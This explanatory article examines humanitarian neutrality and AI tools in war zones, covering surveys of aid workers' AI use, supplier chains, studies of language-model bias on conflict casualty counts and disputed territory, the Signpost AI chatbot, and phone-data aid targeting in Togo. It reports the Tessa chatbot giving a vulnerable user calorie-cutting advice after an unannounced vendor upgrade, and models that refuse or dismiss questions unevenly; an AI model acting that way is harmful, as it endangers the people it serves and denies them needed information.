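# Humanitarian neutrality and AI tools in conflict zones

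## What neutrality means in aid work and where AI tools enter it

Humanitarian neutrality is the rule that an aid organisation working in a war takes no side, either in the fighting or in the political, racial, religious and ideological disputes around it. The rule helps aid workers reach people in need, because a food convoy crossing a front line needs the consent of the armies on both sides, and neither will consent if it thinks the convoy is helping the enemy. Since about 2022, aid workers have also come to rely on artificial intelligence (AI) to translate, draft reports, search documents and answer questions from displaced people. Companies that answer to particular governments build and host most of these tools, and some of these companies also sell to armed forces.

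### The four principles

Neutrality is one of four principles that most aid organisations profess. The Red Cross proclaimed them in Vienna in 1965, along with three others about how it is organised. The UN General Assembly endorsed humanity, neutrality and impartiality in resolution 46/182 of 1991 and added independence in 2004. OCHA (2023), the UN's humanitarian coordination office, defines all four. Humanity is the duty to address suffering wherever it occurs, to protect life and health, and to ensure respect for human beings. Impartiality means giving aid according to need alone, with the most urgent cases first, regardless of nationality, race, gender, belief, class or politics. Neutrality means not taking sides in hostilities or joining in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies. Independence means keeping decisions about aid separate from the political, economic, military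 or other objectives anyone else has in the area.

The Red Cross text on independence is narrower than the UN wording and deals with governments. A national society helps its government and obeys its laws, but must keep enough autonomy to act on the principles. The UN wording covers economic objectives and any actor, so it also applies to the commercial aims of a software company. How far the principles legally bind an organisation depends, according to *It's all relative*, on their source for that kind of actor. A UN agency, a national Red Cross society and a small charity do not share one source.

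An organisation can keep one humanitarian principle and break another, as a few invented cases show. If a surgical team treats the wounded of both armies strictly by urgency while its director publicly calls for one army to win, the treatment is impartial but the organisation is not neutral. An agency that stays silent about the war but registers people only through a smartphone app is neutral but not impartial, because villages without a signal get no food. A charity that lets a donor government choose the districts it serves has given up its independence, even if the government chooses the neediest. An agency can also be neutral, independent and impartial in its distributions, yet fail the principle of humanity by guarding its fingerprint records so badly that a militia uses them to hunt people down.

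### Why neutrality is a means

The principles do not rank equally. Pictet's *The Fundamental Principles of the Red Cross*, the movement's own commentary on the 1965 text, places humanity and impartiality among the ends of aid work and neutrality and independence among the means. The sentence on neutrality opens with its reason, "in order to continue to enjoy the confidence of all", and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) keeps that wording in *Our Fundamental Principles*. Some people have found the ban on taking sides in "hostilities" too curt. Pictet calls the ban obvious but essential, and agrees in *The Fundamental Principles of the Red Cross (V)* (2010), an online instalment of the commentary, that it should cover every form of conflict, including civil wars and internal disorders.

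According to OCHA, organisations that act on the principles gain acceptance, meaning the consent of the warring parties and communities around them. Acceptance gives staff safe and lasting access to people in need, so they can hand out aid themselves and check who receives it, which helps to keep it impartial. The ICRC policy adviser Devidal (2024) points out in *Lost in digital translation?* that not every aid group adopts neutrality. Critics dispute whether it is worth keeping. For an organisation that does adopt it, good conduct is not enough. According to the ICRC's *The Fundamental Principles*, the movement must not take sides "or be regarded as doing so".

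### Three questions about neutrality

People who argue about AI and neutrality often treat three questions as one: whether the tool is neutral, whether the organisation is neutral, and whether other people believe the organisation is neutral.

When people ask whether a tool is neutral, they use the word in its everyday sense. Devidal writes that technology is never neutral because it carries the values of those who develop and promote it, and adds in a note that this remark does not concern the humanitarian principle. Coppi (2026), in *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI*, a report for the digital-rights group Access Now, gives an example. The security firm CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, to write computer code. When the testers mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severe security flaws rose to 27.2%,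 almost 50% above the baseline. The researchers thought this was an unintended effect of training the model to comply with Chinese rules. An aid organisation that bought software written this way would have a tool with a political flaw, but it would not have taken a side by buying it.

An aid organisation's neutrality depends on what it publishes, whom it serves, and what information it hands over and to whom. If a model drafts a statement in one army's vocabulary and an editor corrects it, the organisation is still neutral, but issuing the draft uncorrected under its own name would mean taking part in the controversy.

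What people believe about an aid organisation's neutrality can differ from how it actually behaves. A commander who learns that an organisation stores its files with a supplier of the enemy may turn a convoy back, even if nobody ever looked at the files. Another organisation may leak records to one army for years and keep everyone's trust. Evaluators can judge a tool by testing its outputs and an organisation by reading its contracts, statements and data-sharing records. To learn what others believe, they have to ask the commanders and residents concerned, which is much harder to do in a war.

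### Devidal's account of the strain on each principle

Devidal's article, written in a personal capacity, discusses the four principles in turn. Devidal first objects that aid organisations adopt technology to keep up with competitors and satisfy donors, and then look for a need it might meet. Devidal adds that much of the benefit, such as cheaper delivery and better fraud control, goes to the organisations, while the people whose data feed the systems bear most of the risk. Devidal still credits telemedicine, digital cash and data analysis with real benefits, and argues that the principle of humanity obliges organisations to explore such tools.

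An app or chatbot that replaces a trained worker strains the principle of humanity because it removes the contact through which the worker understands a person's situation. Data is the other source of strain. Registration records, combined with other harmless-looking information, can help an armed group locate people, and consent means little when the alternative is to go without aid. Devidal concedes that it is virtually impossible to know whether anyone has used humanitarian data for targeting, and warns against treating the lack of evidence as reassurance. That is a sound reason for caution, though the size of the risk remains unknown.

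Aid becomes less impartial when a system trained on skewed data repeats the skew at scale. It also becomes less impartial when a vendor conceals how its software ranks people, because the aid organisation then cannot explain why it helped some before others. In 2023 about 2.7 billion people had no internet connection, many of them in regions where humanitarian needs are concentrated, so an analysis of digital traces will tend to understate what they need.

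On neutrality, Devidal argues that choosing a supplier increasingly looks political. American, Chinese and European companies obey different laws and have close ties to different states. Armed forces paid for the early development of many digital technologies and still use the same brands as aid organisations, so observers may take a shared supplier as a sign of affiliation. Devidal cites the partnership between the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) and Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for security agencies, and mentions authorities who allegedly stopped WFP aid over fears about its biometric records.

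Aid organizations lose some independence when a donor or host state prescribes a product, and more if leaving a vendor later becomes too costly, which Devidal calls vendor lock-in. Devidal also describes a ratchet effect, in which tools brought in for an emergency stay after it ends and older skills disappear. Many aid workers who coordinate by smartphone, for example, no longer know how to use the VHF radios they would need if the network went down.

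These arguments differ in strength. Outsiders can observe and count digital exclusion and lock-in, but the claim about perception rests on examples that Devidal calls anecdotal. Devidal also grants that organisations often have no adequate alternative to brands that are everywhere, which makes their choice of supplier weaker evidence of loyalty. If every ministry, hospital and charity in a country runs the same office software, a commander learns little from seeing it on an aid worker's laptop. The commander would learn more from seeing a specialised product made by a company known for military work. The ranking of the principles also matters. If neutrality is a means, a tool that reaches many more people could justify some damage to an organisation's image, as long as the damage doesn't stop the organisation from reaching them.

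### How many aid workers use AI, and for what

In 2021 only a handful of aid organisations were exploring AI, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Humanitarian AI revisited*. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led more of them to do so, and shrinking budgets then gave them another reason to turn to AI. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* calls AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity".

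The best-known figures come from the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025), a survey of 2,539 people in 144 countries and territories. The academy ran it with Data Friendly Space, a non-profit that owns an AI platform for aid work. They repeated the survey in January 2026 and summarise its 1,729 responses in the academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026).

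| Share of respondents who… | May–June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| have used AI tools for work | 93% | 95.3% |
| use them daily or weekly | 70% | 75.0% |
| use commercial tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot | 69% | 67.8% |
| use AI agents, which take actions for the user | not asked | 29.8% |
| call AI widely integrated in their organisation | 8% | 9.0% |
| report a formal AI policy | 22% | 23.3% |
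| think AI has improved efficiency | 47% | 64.6% |

The 8% is a share of people, though Coppi repeats it as a share of organisations. Respondents chose to take part, and in 2025 they came largely through the two organisations' networks, including users of an online learning platform. The 93% therefore probably overstates use among aid workers generally, and changes of one or two percentage points between the surveys mean little. The rise in the share who find AI useful is harder to dismiss. Daily use in 2026 was high in some very difficult settings, including Sudan, where 60% of respondents used AI daily. Only 13% of respondents from local organisations reported an AI policy, compared with 39% of those in UN agencies.

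Aid organisations mostly use AI for writing, editing, research, summaries and translation. Some have also built tools for document analysis. The Norwegian Refugee Council has a system that searches its internal knowledge, and the UN refugee agency has an assistant that helps lawyers establish what rights a refugee has in a given country, according to *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News.

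Chatbots put aid recipients in direct contact with a model. Signpost AI, a project led by the International Rescue Committee, limits its chatbots to low-risk questions. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, so the model answers from documents that staff have approved, and people review the results. Coppi found that most earlier chatbots in front-line services were short-lived and followed fixed rules, without AI.

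Forecasting is more mature, especially for weather and disasters. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, is piloting flood forecasts that trigger payments before the water arrives. Disha, a UN initiative with Google and McKinsey as partners, analyses anonymised phone data to see where people are fleeing and compares satellite images to find damaged buildings. These examples concern natural disasters, but in a war, data on where people are fleeing would also interest the armies.

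Aid agencies adopted biometric matching, which checks a face, iris or fingerprint against a register, early on to prevent fraud, but adoption has levelled off after years of controversy. In logistics, the ICRC has been exploring forecasts of medical deliveries in war zones. After losing drivers on dangerous routes, WFP is preparing to test a truck that someone in a safe place would steer remotely over the last stretch. The truck comes from Ukraine and its control technology from the German Aerospace Centre, so even a vehicle links the agency to its suppliers' countries.

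Most of the AI systems that Coppi's interviewees described are still pilot projects with a single task, and the great majority of the experts doubted that AI would transform their organisations.

### How AI gets into an organisation

Coppi conducted 70 interviews and two workshops and concluded that AI mostly enters organisations without a formal decision. Organisations buy or license some tools and develop others, alone or with partners. Staff bring in more on their own initiative, on office devices or personal phones. One aid worker in Lebanon told the Humanitarian Leadership Academy that they had paid privately for an AI agent to make their team's use of AI safer. Vendors add the rest through updates to products the organisation already owns, which may require only a click on new terms of use. Purchasing rules cover what an organisation buys and part of what it develops.

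A vendor's update can change what a chatbot tells people, as happened in a case outside war zones. The US National Eating Disorders Association used a chatbot called Tessa, which gave answers that researchers had written in advance. Its vendor, Cass, upgraded it to a version that generated its own text, and Tessa began giving users potentially harmful advice. Cass said the contract allowed the upgrade. The association's leaders said that nobody had told them about it and that they would not have approved it.

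Coppi's definition of an algorithmic system includes software that makes predictions from ordinary statistics, so the finding is not only about language models. Interviewees with purchasing experience also said they met products falsely labelled as AI more often than products with undisclosed AI. So hidden features are a real problem, but a search for them will turn up many false alarms.

### The chain from aid recipient to government

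Suppose a displaced man in a contested town asks an aid organisation's chatbot which clinic is open. The organisation chose the chatbot and the documents it draws on. His message passes through an application vendor's software to an AI provider, which runs the model on a cloud host's machines. Metadata such as the time, his device and perhaps his location travels with the question. Each company must obey the laws of its home country.

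| Party | What it controls | Where neutrality can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Aid recipient | Whether to ask, register or share information | He believes the organisation serves the enemy and stays away |
| Aid organisation | The choice of tools, the data it enters, the text it publishes | Staff publish one side's wording or enter records that could expose people |
| Application vendor | Features, updates, connections to other companies | An update sends data to a company that the organisation never vetted |
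| AI provider | The model and the queries it receives | Answers favour one side, or the provider also supplies an army |
| Cloud host | Storage and computing power | A party to the conflict uses the same host, or the host suspends the account |
| Home government | The law that binds each company | It demands data, orders a service stopped, or is itself fighting |

One company can supply several of the links. Microsoft can provide an organisation's office software, its AI assistant and its cloud, so one dispute can affect all three. The links can also fall under different governments. Devidal imagines an operation in Africa that runs American tools over Chinese infrastructure under the data rules of European donors.

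An aid organisation can usually see only the company it signed with, not that company's suppliers. Several experts told Coppi that vetting had become a box-checking exercise in which each side trusts the other to have done the work. Businesses in general do little better. In a 2021 British government survey, 12% reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers and 5% looked at their wider supply chain. A check made at signing can also go out of date. The International Rescue Committee announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024 to support the schooling of children in crises, and by early 2026 OpenAI had agreed to supply AI to the US Department of War. An aid organisation normally has no contract about the tool with the companies' home government, yet that government can give orders to every company involved in supplying the tool.

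## What language models say about a war

An aid worker who summarises a week of fighting has to mention deaths, places and armed groups, and the warring parties often dispute all of these. Many aid workers now draft such summaries with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. If that text treats the two sides unequally, the model's answers can too. A chatbot can also send such an answer, unedited, to someone who asked for help.

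### Casualty counts in two languages

The first detailed evidence concerned death tolls. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5, the model that then ran ChatGPT, how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. They picked the strikes at random from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's database, which records the date and place of each event. For each strike, they asked the question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked, then translated the answers into English. They told the model to act as an expert in quantitative military history because it gave too few exact numbers under more ordinary instructions.

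The tolls were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with margins of 11 and 12 points. Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew, but Kurdish has far fewer than Turkish, so the amount of text in each language cannot explain both gaps. The model was also much more likely in the attacker's language to deny a strike or describe a different event. It did so 50 times in Hebrew compared with seven in Arabic, and 52 times in Turkish compared with none in Kurdish.

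The wording also differed by language. Arabic answers about what had happened in a strike mentioned killed children six times as often as Hebrew answers, while the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often. "Hamas" was the fourth most common word in the Hebrew answers but was not in the top 15 in the Arabic ones. An organisation with one office drafting in Hebrew and another in Arabic could have unintentionally issued two different accounts of the same strike.

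Researchers work out such a gap from repeated answers, because a model can give a different number each time. Suppose they ask about one strike 50 times in each language and get these invented results:

| | Language of the people attacked | Attacker's language |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that give a number | 50 | 40 |
| Average of those numbers | 20 | 14 |
| Answers that deny the strike | 0 | 10 |
| Average if a denial counts as zero | 20 | 11.2 |

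Among the answers that give a number, the gap is (20 − 14) / 20, or 30%. If a denial counts as zero deaths, the gap grows to (20 − 11.2) / 20, or 44%. Steinert and Kazenwadel leave the denials out of their figures, and counting them as zero would push the average gap above 50%. A reader who gets a denial will probably think that nobody died, although a denial is not really an estimate of zero. A difference of six deaths may also be chance if the numbers in one language run from 5 to 60 and the researchers ask only a few times.

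GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but a rerun on GPT-4 with ten strikes from each conflict showed the same pattern. That sample is too small to estimate how large the gap was.

### How an answer comes to favour one side

Developers first train a model mostly on web text, and the model answers a question mainly from text in the language of the question. Steinert and Kazenwadel searched Turkish news for the 50 Turkish strikes and found a death toll for only one. When there is so little text about an event, a model tends to describe a better-known one instead. When asked in Turkish about strikes on Kurds, GPT-3.5 often reported 13 dead Turkish soldiers in a cave. This was apparently a garbled version of the 2021 killing of 13 Turkish citizens by the PKK, the Kurdish armed group.

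Governments add to the imbalance by publishing large amounts of free text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the state's articles, 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the matching text.

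The team tested whether scripted articles change a model's answers by giving Llama 2, an older model from Meta, extra training on them. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Nine research assistants then compared unlabelled answers from GPT-3.5, a commercial model, to the same questions in Chinese and English. They picked the Chinese answer as more favourable to the government in 75.3% of cases, but did no better than chance on questions unrelated to China.

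The pattern also held across 37 other countries, each home to most speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models gave more favorable answers about the government in the local language than in English. The experiment with Llama 2 shows causation, but only in a small model. The results for commercial models are correlations, because companies do not reveal what they train on. The questions were also about leaders and institutions, so applying the findings to battle reports is an extrapolation, though a fairly modest one, since governments at war usually tighten control of the news.

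After this first stage, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can remove a slant, add one or leave it unchanged. *WarBias* (2026) tested whether models prefer a stereotype about Ukraine's displaced people and veterans or its opposite, with a score near 50% meaning balance. In Ukrainian, Google's Gemma-3-12B preferred the stereotype about displaced people 73.9% of the time. Of two models built on Gemma 3, MamayLM-12B scored almost the same, at 72.3%, while Lapa-12B showed no clear preference about displaced people. Gemma-3-12B was balanced in English, so an aid organisation that tested it only in English would have missed its bias against the displaced people the organisation serves.

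Vendors also impose content rules. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese regulations that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Companies elsewhere intervene too, sometimes by mistake. According to Waight and colleagues, the American firm xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it towards one political topic. A vendor can enforce its rules through training, hidden instructions or a filter that blocks certain answers, and the customer usually cannot tell which.

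Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. The software searches for pages relevant to the question and gives the model passages from them along with the question. This helps with recent events, but it also gives propaganda a faster route into answers. A page planted in the morning can turn up in an answer the same evening, while text meant to influence training has no effect until developers collect it and build a new model. Propaganda can most easily influence answers to questions that few other pages cover, such as who shelled a particular village last night. Because the pages change constantly, a test of a chatbot is weak evidence of what it will answer a few days later. Waight and colleagues studied training, not search, but they warn that states now have more reason to shape what is freely available online. State media often have an advantage there because, unlike many newspapers,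 they don't charge their readers.

### Tests on newer models

The widest test of language came in September 2026. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, put twenty statements about the war in Ukraine to GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages. The statements formed ten pairs, each with one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian version. One pair, for example, lays substantial responsibility for the war on NATO's expansion and on Russia's expansionist policy. Each model rated its agreement with each statement ten times in each language, which made 67,200 ratings. For each pair, Chupilkin took the average agreement with the pro-Russian statement (R), subtracted the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian one (U), and then averaged the ten differences:

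B = (1/10) × Σ (R − U)

A balance (B) of −100 would mean complete agreement with the Ukrainian statements and complete disagreement with the Russian ones, and +100 the reverse.

The answers leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. The balance, where a more negative score is more pro-Ukrainian, was −70.49 in Ukrainian, −53.87 in Swedish, −44.97 in Russian and −42.72 in Mandarin. The lean was weakest, at −27.31, in Sango, an official language of the Central African Republic, where Russian military contractors have supported the army. Answers were more pro-Ukrainian in the languages of countries that gave Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies, with a correlation of −0.71 across 41 donors.

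Software translated the statements and checked the translations, but nobody independently confirmed that the statements meant the same thing in all 112 languages. A model that handles Sango poorly may rate a statement near the middle of the scale, which would look like a shift towards Russia. Poor comprehension is much less likely to explain the gap between ratings in Russian and Ukrainian, because current models handle both languages well.

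In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) avoided the translation problem by working only in English and swapping countries. They wrote 61 scenarios of war crimes, aggression and other violations, set in invented places such as "Eastville". A model analysed each scenario twice, with the attacker and victim swapped the second time, and had to classify the act in law, rate its severity or defend one of the sides. Another model then compared the two answers and scored how unequally they treated the countries, from 0 to 15. Seven models from the United States, Europe and China each answered 800 pairs of prompts.

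All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than invented countries or peaceful pairs such as France and Germany. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model, and was largest in the choice of loaded or neutral words. The comparison with peaceful pairs is important because model answers vary even when the countries stay the same, and rewording the opening sentence was enough to produce noticeable differences. China and Taiwan drew the most uneven answers on average, at 5.33, followed by Russia and Ukraine at 5.24 and Israel and Palestine at 4.85. Ethiopia and Eritrea scored only 2.89, perhaps because the models were trained on less text about them.

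Some of the unevenness arose because a model engaged with one version of a scenario but not the other. The two Qwen models dismissed the scenario as false for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of the pairs in conflict or tension. No other model did so in more than 2.8%. The Qwen models also treated countries much less evenly when China was involved. Neither pattern appeared in MiniMax-M2.7, which is also Chinese, or in Mistral-Small-3.2, the only European model. Knowing that a model is Chinese or European is therefore a poor substitute for testing it.

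Language models' answers about disputed territory can depend on both the language of the question and the model's country of origin. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English, and 15 of them gave measurably different answers in the two languages. Some Chinese models refused to answer or repeated the Chinese Communist Party's position. By Ko's scoring, the Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese, while several Western models did worse in Chinese. Chinese training text could explain the Western models' worse results in Chinese, but not the Chinese models' worse results in English. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) compared five models from Korea, China, Japan and the United States. Differences on factual questions came mostly from the language of the question,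 whereas the model's country of origin mattered more on disputes, especially those involving that country.

A model's wording can favour one side of a war even when its forecast does not. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) examined how four models reasoned about the war in Ukraine. The models used between 6.7 and 14.1 success words for every failure word when writing about Russia, and between 1.4 and 2.5 when writing about Ukraine. The model with the most lopsided wording correctly answered that most of the Russian captures in question had not happened. If most of the questions were about whether Russia would take a given town, that would explain part of the imbalance. Still, an aid worker who pasted such text into a report would be describing a steady Russian advance that the model did not predict.

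A place name alone can distort a model's answer, as *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (2026) reports. To measure how closely training text ties a country to war, the study counted phrases such as "bombing in" and "airstrikes in" followed by the country's name. Invented damage in a famous war zone could draw an aid organisation's attention away from real damage somewhere less written about.

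### Balance, neutrality and accuracy

None of these tests has an obvious ideal score. In Chupilkin's test, a balance of zero could mean that a model agreed equally with two claims about Crimea, one based on Russia's historical ties and the other on Ukraine's recognised borders. That would also be a political position, and it would conflict with the UN General Assembly's votes for Ukraine's territorial integrity. An organisation that keeps out of political controversies would endorse neither claim.

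Averaging a model's answers across languages is also a poor way to establish facts. Steinert and Kazenwadel checked GPT-3.5's death tolls for Israeli strikes against Arabic news reports and found them too high in both Hebrew and Arabic. The news reports matched the Uppsala database, so the exaggeration did not come from the Arabic press. The model seems to have used running totals or tolls from deadlier strikes. When the Hebrew answers gave a number, it was usually lower than the Arabic one and so closer to the record, and an average of the two would have been less accurate than the Hebrew figure. But the Hebrew answers also denied more often that the strike had happened at all.

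The warring parties' own figures have the same problem. *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases* combined thousands of reports from the war in Ukraine in a statistical model. Both sides probably overstated the other's personnel losses, and Russian sources understated Russia's own. If so, Russia's actual losses lie between the two sides' claims, but not necessarily at the midpoint.

A model can also appear balanced by refusing everyone equally. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, had the lowest unevenness score in Abboud and colleagues' test, partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario. Such refusals don't help a person who needs to know whether fighting has closed the road to a hospital. Accuracy does not guarantee neutrality either. An organisation may know which army hit a clinic and still raise it only in private with that army's commanders, because it could lose its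 access to the patients if it accused the army publicly. When it does publish a death toll, it can state who counted the dead and when, information that is missing from a number generated from training text.

### Signpost AI and retrieval from vetted documents

A chatbot can avoid many of these disputes by answering only low-risk questions from approved text, as Signpost AI does. Signpost, the online information service behind it, has reached more than 20 million people since 2015. Signpost's *A Non-Technical Explainer* shows how the chatbot handles a question from Abbas, a 29-year-old in Baghdad who asks over WhatsApp how to get a passport.

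The software first identifies the type of request and picks out the key words. It converts them into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares these with the vectors of almost 30,000 articles that Signpost has written and copies the closest passages. A language model then receives the passages, the question and 166 standing rules. One rule requires the model to answer only from the passages and otherwise to explain the limits of its knowledge. A second program checks the draft against 58 further rules and rewrites it if it breaks one. Abbas then receives the answer with its sources listed underneath. ABC News reported that local organisations vet the information. The pilot used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

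The International Rescue Committee reports that answers in early pilots met its quality standards about 75% of the time and that staff productivity rose by nearly 70%. Staff had to review the answers before sending them. Signpost's quality framework measures sensitivity to trauma, attention to the person's actual concern, safety, and honesty about what the chatbot can do. The safety measure bans political statements. The team considered adding accuracy as a separate measure but judged that these four partly covered it. If the pilots used this framework, the 75% figure is not the share of answers that were correct.

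Human review has loosened over time. Signpost's early guidance barred its teams from sending clients generated replies that a moderator had not read. Signpost planned a risk assessment for 2025 to help decide whether AI should deal with clients directly. The International Rescue Committee now describes pilots in eight countries, and in some of them the system engages with users directly. *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*, a project page on the website data.org, gives the number of people served as 9,202 and names six of the pilot countries: Kenya, Greece, Italy, El Salvador, Mexico and Libya. Libya is the only one of the six that has had a recent civil war. The published results are therefore little evidence of how the system would fare where two armies both watch what an aid organisation tells people.

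Retrieval solves some problems. The answer can be as recent as the articles, staff can correct a mistake by editing one page, and a reader can check the source. If the articles use names for a town or a militia that all sides tolerate, the model will tend to repeat them. A page that a government planted on the web cannot enter the collection unless a staff member allows it.

Staff still choose what the library contains. If it lists 40 clinics on one side of a front line and three on the other because the second side's authorities share no data, the answers will send people to the first side. Local organisations that vet the articles may have their own loyalties. The language model still writes the sentences, so it can revert to wording it learned in training, particularly when a question uses one side's vocabulary. The search may also find the wrong passage, especially in languages the software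 handles poorly. Signpost admits that the chatbot gives wrong answers.

It is not always clear which questions are low-risk. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested safety filters on asylum questions in English and Farsi. In one, an Iranian asylum seeker abroad asks whether their parents can send cryptocurrency to pay for their studies, and which sanctions exemptions apply. The person wants help with school fees, but the answer depends on sanctions that other governments have placed on Iran.

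### Tests expire when the vendor changes the product

Two small studies found that the original version of Tessa, an eating-disorders chatbot, reduced people's concerns about their weight, according to KSHB's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful*. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa's designers had ruled out generated replies because they thought the technology was not ready for these patients. After Tessa's vendor, Cass, upgraded it in 2022, the studies no longer applied to the version that patients were using.

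Warnings came before the scandal. In October 2022 the head of another charity sent in screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks. Cass removed the text and attributed it to the prewritten script, but the researchers denied writing it. Early in 2023 a generated answer broke the association's guidelines, and Cass fixed that too. In May a consultant named Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot and received advice to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. By then the association had announced it was closing its human helpline.

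Tessa was unrelated to war, and its change from scripted to generated text was larger than most updates. But a humanitarian chatbot has more parts that can change, including the language model, the hidden instructions, the search software and the filters, and different companies may control them. An update to any of these could change how the chatbot names a disputed town in one language without changing its English answers. Waight and colleagues have rerun several of their tests on newer models for this reason, and an aid organisation can do the same on a small scale. It can ask the chatbot a fixed list of sensitive questions, many times each, in every language it serves. It can repeat the test on a schedule as well as after announced updates, since the vendor may not announce them all. The eating disorders association disabled Tessa less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it her screenshots,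 but this was months after the upgrade.

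## Models that estimate need and select aid recipients

Some models rank villages or people, and aid organisations use the ranking to decide who gets food or cash first. Funding cuts are making that choice harsher. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) quotes OECD figures that put the fall in humanitarian aid from donor governments at 35.8% in 2025. The UN counted 239 million people in need for 2026, and the narrowest version of its appeal aims to help 87 million. If missing data causes a model to rank some villages below others with equal need, the aid becomes less impartial. If those villages all lie behind one front line, the aid organisation can also appear to be taking sides.

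### How a phone record becomes a ranking

The best-documented case is Novissi, a cash programme that Togo's government launched in April 2020 for people who had lost work in the pandemic. The government and the charity GiveDirectly later extended it to poor rural areas, but had money for only 29% of residents and no register of incomes. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the method used instead.

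The team first ranked Togo's cantons, the country's smallest districts, by wealth. A model had already used satellite images to estimate the relative wealth of each 2.4-by-2.4-kilometre square. The team averaged these estimates within each canton, giving more weight to squares where more people lived. The programme then went to the 100 poorest of 397 cantons.

Next, the team ranked people by estimated poverty. Interviewers phoned 8,915 subscribers and asked about their households and possessions. The team turned the answers into poverty scores with a proxy means test, a formula that estimates living standards from facts that are easy to ask about. A model learned to predict these scores from patterns of phone use, then scored the other subscribers from their phone records alone. People who scored below a cut-off could receive the money.

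A war can disrupt each step on one side of a front line and leave the other side untouched.

| Step | What can go wrong on one side |
|---|---|
| Score places from satellite images | A government restricts the images, or an old census puts people where they no longer live |
| Interview a sample to get labels | The authorities there block the interviewers |
| Collect phone records | Towers are down, or people use a network that shares no data |
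| Train the model | It has few examples from that side, where phone habits may differ |
| Register and pay people | They have no signal, or no identity card that the programme accepts |

Past aid can also distort the training data, including the labels. Haas (2025), in *How AI learns, and what it misses*, warns that data often cluster where donors ran projects or journalists went. A model trained on such data can learn to rate more visible places as more urgent.

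### Exclusion error and the impartiality gap

The exclusion error for a group is the share of its needy members that a selection method leaves out. The impartiality gap between two groups is the difference between their exclusion errors.

Suppose a front line runs through a province, with 10,000 people in need on each side. Phone data cover 80% of those in the west and 40% of those in the east, where shelling has destroyed many towers. On both sides, the model selects 75% of the people in need whom the data cover.

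| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| People in need | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Visible in phone data | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Selected | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Missed | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| Exclusion error | 40% | 70% |

The impartiality gap is 30 percentage points, although the model is equally accurate for everyone it can see. If v is the share of needy people who are visible and s is the share of those whom the model selects, then:

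Exclusion error = 1 − (v × s)

When the model selects the same share (s) of visible needy people on both sides, the gap is s × (v in the west − v in the east), where v is the share of needy people who are visible. Here that is 0.75 × 0.40, or 30 percentage points. A better model therefore widens the gap. If it selected 90% of the visible needy, it would miss 2,800 people in the west and 6,400 in the east. Both figures are lower than before, but the gap would grow to 36 points. An organisation that tested the model only on phone users would find no gap.

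### What Togo's programme achieved

The phone model in Togo missed 53% of the people it was meant to find, the poorest 29% of subscribers in the 100 cantons. The government's other options would have missed more. Choosing whole prefectures, which are larger districts, would have missed 61%, and choosing whole cantons 67%. Random selection would have missed about 70%, and the programme's original rule, which favoured informal workers, 78%.

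The 53% exclusion error covers only people with phones. In rural Togo, 71% of men had one, but only 33% of women. Aiken and colleagues found that the ranking did not systematically disadvantage women or any ethnic group, but they could check only households with phone records. If the model finds 47% of poor phone owners of either sex, counting people without phones as missed raises the exclusion error to about 67% for men and 84% for women. This rough estimate probably overstates the gap, since people could register their own SIM card on a borrowed phone.

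The registration process excluded many more. Only 35% to 46% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. Everyone also needed a voter card. In a civil war, one party to the conflict would probably issue those cards.

The model also became less accurate quickly. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, precision (the share of selected people who were really poor) fell by 10% to 14%, which almost eliminated the advantage over choosing whole districts. A moving front line can empty a town in much less than 18 months.

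### Blocked surveys and partial censuses

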